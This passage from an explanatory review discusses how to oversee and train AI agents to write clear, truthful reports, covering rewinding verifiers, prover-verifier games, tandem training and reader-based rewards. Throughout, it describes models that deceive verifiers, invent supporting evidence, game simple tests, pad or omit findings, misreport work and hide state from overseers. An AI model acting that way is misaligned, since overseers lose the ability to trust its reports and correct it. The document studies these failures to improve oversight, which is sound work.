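Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, address a different weakness of questioning a model: a dishonest model can adjust each answer to fit the ones before. Their verifier saves the model's state and restores it before each new question, so the model has no memory of its earlier answers. Unlike debate, this method doesn't assume that at least one of two models is truthful. In a small test with an image classifier, the verifier needed about 76 calls to the classifier to check a result that would have taken up to 67 million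 calls to compute directly.

The guarantee applies only to results that would stay the same if a small share of the underlying facts were different. A false result then rests on many false facts, and a random sample will probably include one of them. But many of the problems that matter in an agent's work depend on only a few actions. A single command can delete every customer's basket, and a random sample of a few dozen actions from a long session could easily miss it.

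Rewinding also fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore. Many agents keep notes and memory files, so an overseer questioning an agent this way would have to restore those files along with the conversation.

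## Training experiments and the signals that reward intelligible reports

Overseers would have fewer questions if agents learned to write clear reports. Whether agents learn this through reinforcement learning depends on who scores the reports and what the scorer has seen.

### What each signal rewards

The simplest signal is a check of the final result, such as a program that tests whether the code works. The program doesn't read the report, so the shop's agent would get the same reward for writing "K wiped" as for writing a clear sentence about the saved baskets.

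Rewarding only the result can make a model's writing harder to understand. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

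Developers also train reward models to predict which of two responses people will prefer. One source of these preferences is Chatbot Arena, where users submit their own prompts and compare the outputs of two models (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). These users have usually seen almost everything the model has, so their choices probably teach a reward model little about names that come from an agent's tool outputs. A rater who has seen only the requester's messages would have reason to prefer a report that explains R07, while one who has also read the agent's notes might find the explanation unnecessary.

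A model judge that reads the full record can check whether the report is true. But the record also identifies R07, so the judge doesn't flag the term as unclear to the requester. Telling the judge to ignore this information may not help much, since Christian and Mazor found that such instructions did not remove the influence of information already in a model's context.

The remaining option is a reader model restricted to what the overseer has seen. Suppose the shop's agent could send either of two reports, both true and both covering the same ten facts. Report A uses the agent's labels and takes 100 tokens. Report B defines the labels and takes 150. A model with the record writes one question about each fact, and another model answers them from the report:

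**score = share of questions answered − 0.001 × length in tokens**

| Signal | Report A | Report B | Which report it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the final result | 1.00 | 1.00 | Neither |
| Judge with the full record | 1.0 − 0.10 = **0.90** | 1.0 − 0.15 = **0.85** | A |
| Reader with only the owner's context | 0.4 − 0.10 = **0.30** | 0.9 − 0.15 = **0.75** | B |

A smaller length penalty would not correct the result in the second row. B's extra 50 tokens add nothing for a judge that already knows the labels, so A scores higher at any penalty above zero. The restricted reader prefers B until the penalty exceeds 0.01 per token. A developer who combined a well-informed judge with a length penalty could therefore train an agent to leave its labels unexplained, even if the judge read every report carefully.

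The restricted reader cannot supply this reward alone, because someone with the record has to write the questions and mark the answers. Using the same questions to score every draft report on the same piece of work reduces this effort. Jiang and colleagues used their restricted reader to test instructions, rewriting and choosing among drafts, but they did not train an agent with it.

Some evidence suggests that existing reward models don't measure how useful a text is to a weaker reader. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models increasingly long portions of 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from 12 open models, and measured how often the small models then reached the right answer. The scores that open reward models gave the reasoning did not reflect how much it helped the small models.

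More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, ranked 11th for helpfulness, while Kimi K2 Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first. So a model can be accurate and still write reasoning that is useful to others. These results come from reasoning traces for problems with known answers and may not hold for reports.

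### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep the solutions readable by training a large model, the prover, against a smaller one, the verifier. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier scores how likely each is to be correct. The verifier should accept the prover's correct solutions (completeness) and reject incorrect ones, even those written to fool it (soundness). Cem Anil and others had proposed games of this kind in 2021.

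The prover has two roles. In its helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role it should write incorrect ones that do. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. It trains on equal numbers of both, from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives a problem and a role, and writes several solutions.
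3. Software compares each answer with the known one and gives a reward that depends on the role and on the verifier's score.
4. The next round starts again from the original models, but the verifier's training examples now include solutions from the latest prover.

The reward that worked best compares a solution's score with the batch average. If a helpful prover writes a correct solution that scores 2 points above average, it earns 2. An incorrect solution with the same score earns −2, and any solution below the average earns −1, even a correct one. In the sneaky role, the incorrect solution earns 2 and the correct one −2. The helpful prover therefore has to be right and convincing. The sneaky prover produces the mistakes that the next verifier learns to catch.

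By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the prover solved many more problems. It solved about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

The method worked when training the prover had taken roughly 60 to 1,000 times as much computation as training the verifier. With a factor of 10,000, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to follow, perhaps because a very capable verifier does not need clear solutions. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that other settings would have made the method work in these two cases.

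The models are now old, and the human test measured only whether contractors could tell right solutions from wrong ones, not whether they could explain them. The experiment is still one of the few in which training against a model made text easier for people to check.

### A separate translator

In mathematics, the solution is both the work and the explanation, so rewarding clear explanation can interfere with the work. To avoid this, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, train a solver only for correct answers, then leave it unchanged and train a translator to turn its solutions into a form that a smaller verifier can check.

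The translator also has two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong, while the sneaky translator is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a wrong one. If the solver was wrong, the faithful translator loses reward for making the answer unusually convincing.

| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
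| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| The same solver with a translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator thus removed almost all of the tax, but the last row probably exaggerates the advantage. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their ordinary prover could not reason before it wrote its proof, which may have hurt its accuracy. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, though they noticed the text became shorter and better organized.

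In this experiment, a translation is "faithful" if the final answer stays the same, so the translator could replace the solver's argument with a completely different one. A new valid proof is as good as the old one, but a tidy account of tests that the shop's agent never ran would be a false report. A translator for agents' reports would have to preserve what happened as well as the conclusion. Jiang and colleagues' rewriting model, which worked from the record, came closer to this.

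An agent usually writes its report after it has finished the task, so the work and the explanation are already partly separate. Training the agent to write clear reports may therefore reduce its task performance only slightly. It could still cause some loss, because training the same model to write reports could change how it does the work.

### Where the comparison with mathematics breaks down

Kirchner and colleagues' verifier sees the same problem as the prover and lacks only skill, so a good enough verifier could find an error by reading the solution. An overseer who reads "I also tested the site in Firefox" may be an excellent programmer and still not be able to tell whether it is true, because the evidence is in the record of the agent's work. A verifier that sees only the report cannot satisfy the soundness condition for a plausible lie about the work, however well it is trained. It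 needs some access to the record or a way to test the result.

The game also requires tasks with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues expect it to be less useful where such answers are hard to collect, and the requester who wanted a few feasible research directions had none to check against. Developers could instead use tasks where they know certain facts in advance, such as which file they deleted or what defect they planted. They could then reward a report for stating those facts correctly, but not for making a sensible recommendation about what to do next.

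A mathematical solution can also leave out dead ends without misleading anyone, but leaving them out of an agent's report is often misleading. If the agent tried three fixes and one of them erased data, the owner needs to know, even if the final fix works.

### Training with a weaker partner

In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) have a strong "senior" model and a weaker "junior" model write a solution together. At each boundary, such as the end of a word or sentence, one of them is chosen at random to continue. Only the senior learns, and its reward depends on the final answer. If the senior writes something the junior can't continue, the junior will probably make a mistake, and the senior will lose the reward. The training therefore rewards intelligible writing without anyone having to define what makes a text intelligible.

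In the main test, the senior was a small model specialized in grade-school mathematics. It had learned to repeat each calculation in double angle brackets, a notation the junior did not use. During tandem training, the share of its solutions with this notation fell from 99% to 0% within 20 updates. When the junior worked in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the senior switched from English to that language.

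The senior's accuracy stayed above the junior's, but this doesn't rule out a legibility tax. In English, the junior solved 24% of the problems and the senior had originally solved 39%, so the senior could have lost nearly 15 percentage points and still stayed ahead. Some of the change could be imitation. If the updates reinforce every word of a successful solution, the senior learns to copy the junior's style, whether or not its own style caused any confusion. West and colleagues note that developers can exclude the junior's words from the updates.

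Of these experiments, this one comes closest to removing coined labels, because the senior dropped its notation without any rule against it. But the junior already had all the information in the brackets. A junior that shared the shop agent's working context would know what K meant and could keep using it. Training would discourage the label only if the junior saw just what the owner has seen. That junior would know nothing about the work, so it could not continue the report truthfully, but it could read the finished report and try to make the owner's next decision.

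### Rewards for what readers learn

Another way to score a text is to test readers before and after they read it. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, do this for news articles about scientific papers:

**gain = share correct after reading − share correct before reading**

**normalized gain = gain / (1 − share correct before reading)**

A reader whose score rises from 40% to 88% has a gain of 0.48 and a normalized gain of 0.8, meaning they learned four-fifths of what they had not known.

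In one study, 30 science and engineering undergraduates scored an average of 80% after reading a news article about a paper, 75% after reading the paper's abstract and 49% after reading posts on X about it. The articles took an average of 168 seconds to read and the abstracts took 92, and the difference in how much they raised scores could be due to chance. An overseer with many reports to read might reasonably prefer the abstract, so a reward for learning needs to account for reading time.

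Testing thousands of articles on people would be expensive, so Soós and colleagues built a simulated reader. The obvious approach, asking a language model to answer as a student would, failed badly. The model never said that it didn't know, and the share of its answers that were correct differed from people's by 61 percentage points on average. They made four changes:

- The model played one of five kinds of reader, based on how the students had answered.
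- It wrote down a short memory of the article and answered only from that.
- It could choose "I do not know".
- It gave a probability for each answer, and the software drew one at random using those probabilities.

Together these reduced the average error to 33 points. Giving the model a character to play accounted for only one point of the improvement.

The researchers then had a model write several articles for each abstract, kept those with a positive simulated gain, and trained a small model to imitate them. They compared the trained model with their strongest untrained system, which used the same small model in a multi-step process.

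| | Untrained system | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct before reading | 41.0% | 42.4% |
| Share correct after reading | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| Gain | 0.446 | 0.457 |
| Normalized gain | 0.719 | 0.777 |

These figures come from human readers. The difference was barely statistically significant for normalized gain and not significant for ordinary gain. In a separate comparison, people preferred the trained model's articles 87% of the time. Because the comparison system had no training on articles, some of the benefit may come from imitating good articles rather than from using the simulated reader to choose them. The simulated reader only weakly predicted which topics people would learn more about.

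The before-and-after test would suit agents' reports well. If a reader model can answer a question before it sees the report, the question cannot measure what the report conveyed. The shop owner, for example, already knows that the site was logging customers out, so a report should earn nothing for repeating it.

### How a reader-based reward can fail

A model may earn a reader's reward in ways that don't help the overseer, such as **padding**. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Prasann Singhal and others, in which a model trained on votes from Stack Exchange learned to write longer answers of lower quality. Suppose the shop's agent writes a third report, C, which recounts everything in 600 tokens and lets the restricted reader answer all ten questions. At a penalty of 0.001 per token, C scores 0.40 and B scores 0.75. At 0.0001, C scores 0.94 and B scores 0.885.

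A length penalty is the usual safeguard, but in this example B beats both the padded report and the one full of labels only if the penalty is between about 0.0002 and 0.01. A fixed length limit would avoid having to find that range, though one limit is unlikely to suit both a one-line fix and a week of research.

**Leaving out difficult findings** is another way to avoid confusing the reader. If the reward only penalized expressions the reader can't interpret, "The site is fixed" would score perfectly. The questions should therefore be drawn from the record before the agent writes its report. The checker with the record can also count omissions separately from false statements. Omissions and errors both decreased under Jiang and colleagues' requirements, so clearer reports don't have to leave out content.

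The agent might still learn which questions to expect. Soós and colleagues warn that a model trained for knowledge gain could write articles that make the questions easy to answer but lose nuance, uncertainty or scientific caution. When they asked people to rate the articles' accuracy and completeness, the trained model did not score worse overall. They used the simulated reader only to select examples, partly because direct reinforcement learning could fit the text too closely to the questions or to the simulator's quirks. A developer who did use reinforcement learning could reserve some kinds of question for testing.

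Persuasive but incorrect output is harder to prevent. Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about stories and to write programs. They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

| Task and source of reward | Increase in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs that people approved, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
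| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general human preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct after training, but people approved them more often. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence for wrong answers and to write less readable programs that passed the simple tests people usually tried.

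Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found serious problems with this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They report that the reward models never received the stories and that the model in training received only the beginning of each one, which was not enough to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could not have separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

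Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72% when they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, although it did not get worse. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but Wen and colleagues' percentages are a poor guide to how often ordinary training has that effect.

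A restricted reader of agents' reports is prone to the same mistake as that reward model. Seeing the report but not the work makes it a good judge of whether the report is intelligible but a poor judge of whether it is true, so on its own it would reward any clear and plausible account.

Kirchner and colleagues tested a reward for persuasion alone, giving the prover the verifier's score whether or not its answer was right. Each training round could run until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. Retraining the verifier on the convincing mistakes generally delayed this drop in accuracy, and with some larger verifiers, accuracy eventually stayed at 20% or higher for the full 8,000 training steps. But a pilot study with design flaws found no clear improvement in how well people judged the solutions.

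A safer reward for reports would combine the restricted reader with a checker that has the record, and would give no credit for clarity if the checker finds a false claim. The checker will miss some false claims, as Yang and colleagues' detector did, and an agent trained on this reward might learn to make the kinds it misses. Developers would then have to retrain the checker on new false reports, as the prover-verifier game retrains its verifier on sneaky solutions.

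The last problem is that **the reader model can know too much**. If it can guess what "reader_size: 70B" means, the agent isn't rewarded for explaining it. Jiang and colleagues guard against this by requiring the reader to quote its answers. Soós and colleagues instead limit the reader's memory, let it say it doesn't know, and compare its answers with people's. Even then, their simulated reader knew more than the students before it read anything.

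Training makes this problem worse because the agent adapts to the reader that scores it. In West and colleagues' experiment, the senior learned German when its partner used German. An agent could similarly learn abbreviations that one reader model understands easily but people do not. Using reader models from several families would make such adaptation harder, but tests on people would still be needed because the models may share blind spots.

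### What developers say they train for

Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents about how they want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models' values and behavior, and says that it plays a crucial role in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior.

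Such documents set out aims that a model may not meet. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to the constitution, and promises to be open about the differences, for example in its system cards. It also suggests that developers instruct Claude Fable 5 not to use its working vocabulary in final messages, which would be unnecessary if training had already removed the habit.

The best measurements of reports come from outside the companies. But Jiang and colleagues measured failure rates for the finished Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and these rates don't isolate the effect of either company's document, because the models also differ in their data, training methods and how many tools they used before reporting. The less dense wording in Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't isolate that effect either, because a change between two releases could have many causes.

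A developer could measure the effect of rewarding clear reports by training two copies of a model that differ only in that reward. Both copies would then report on the same completed work, so that differences in how much work each did could not affect the result. People who had seen only the requester's messages would answer questions about each report, and a checker with the record of the work would look for false statements and omissions.
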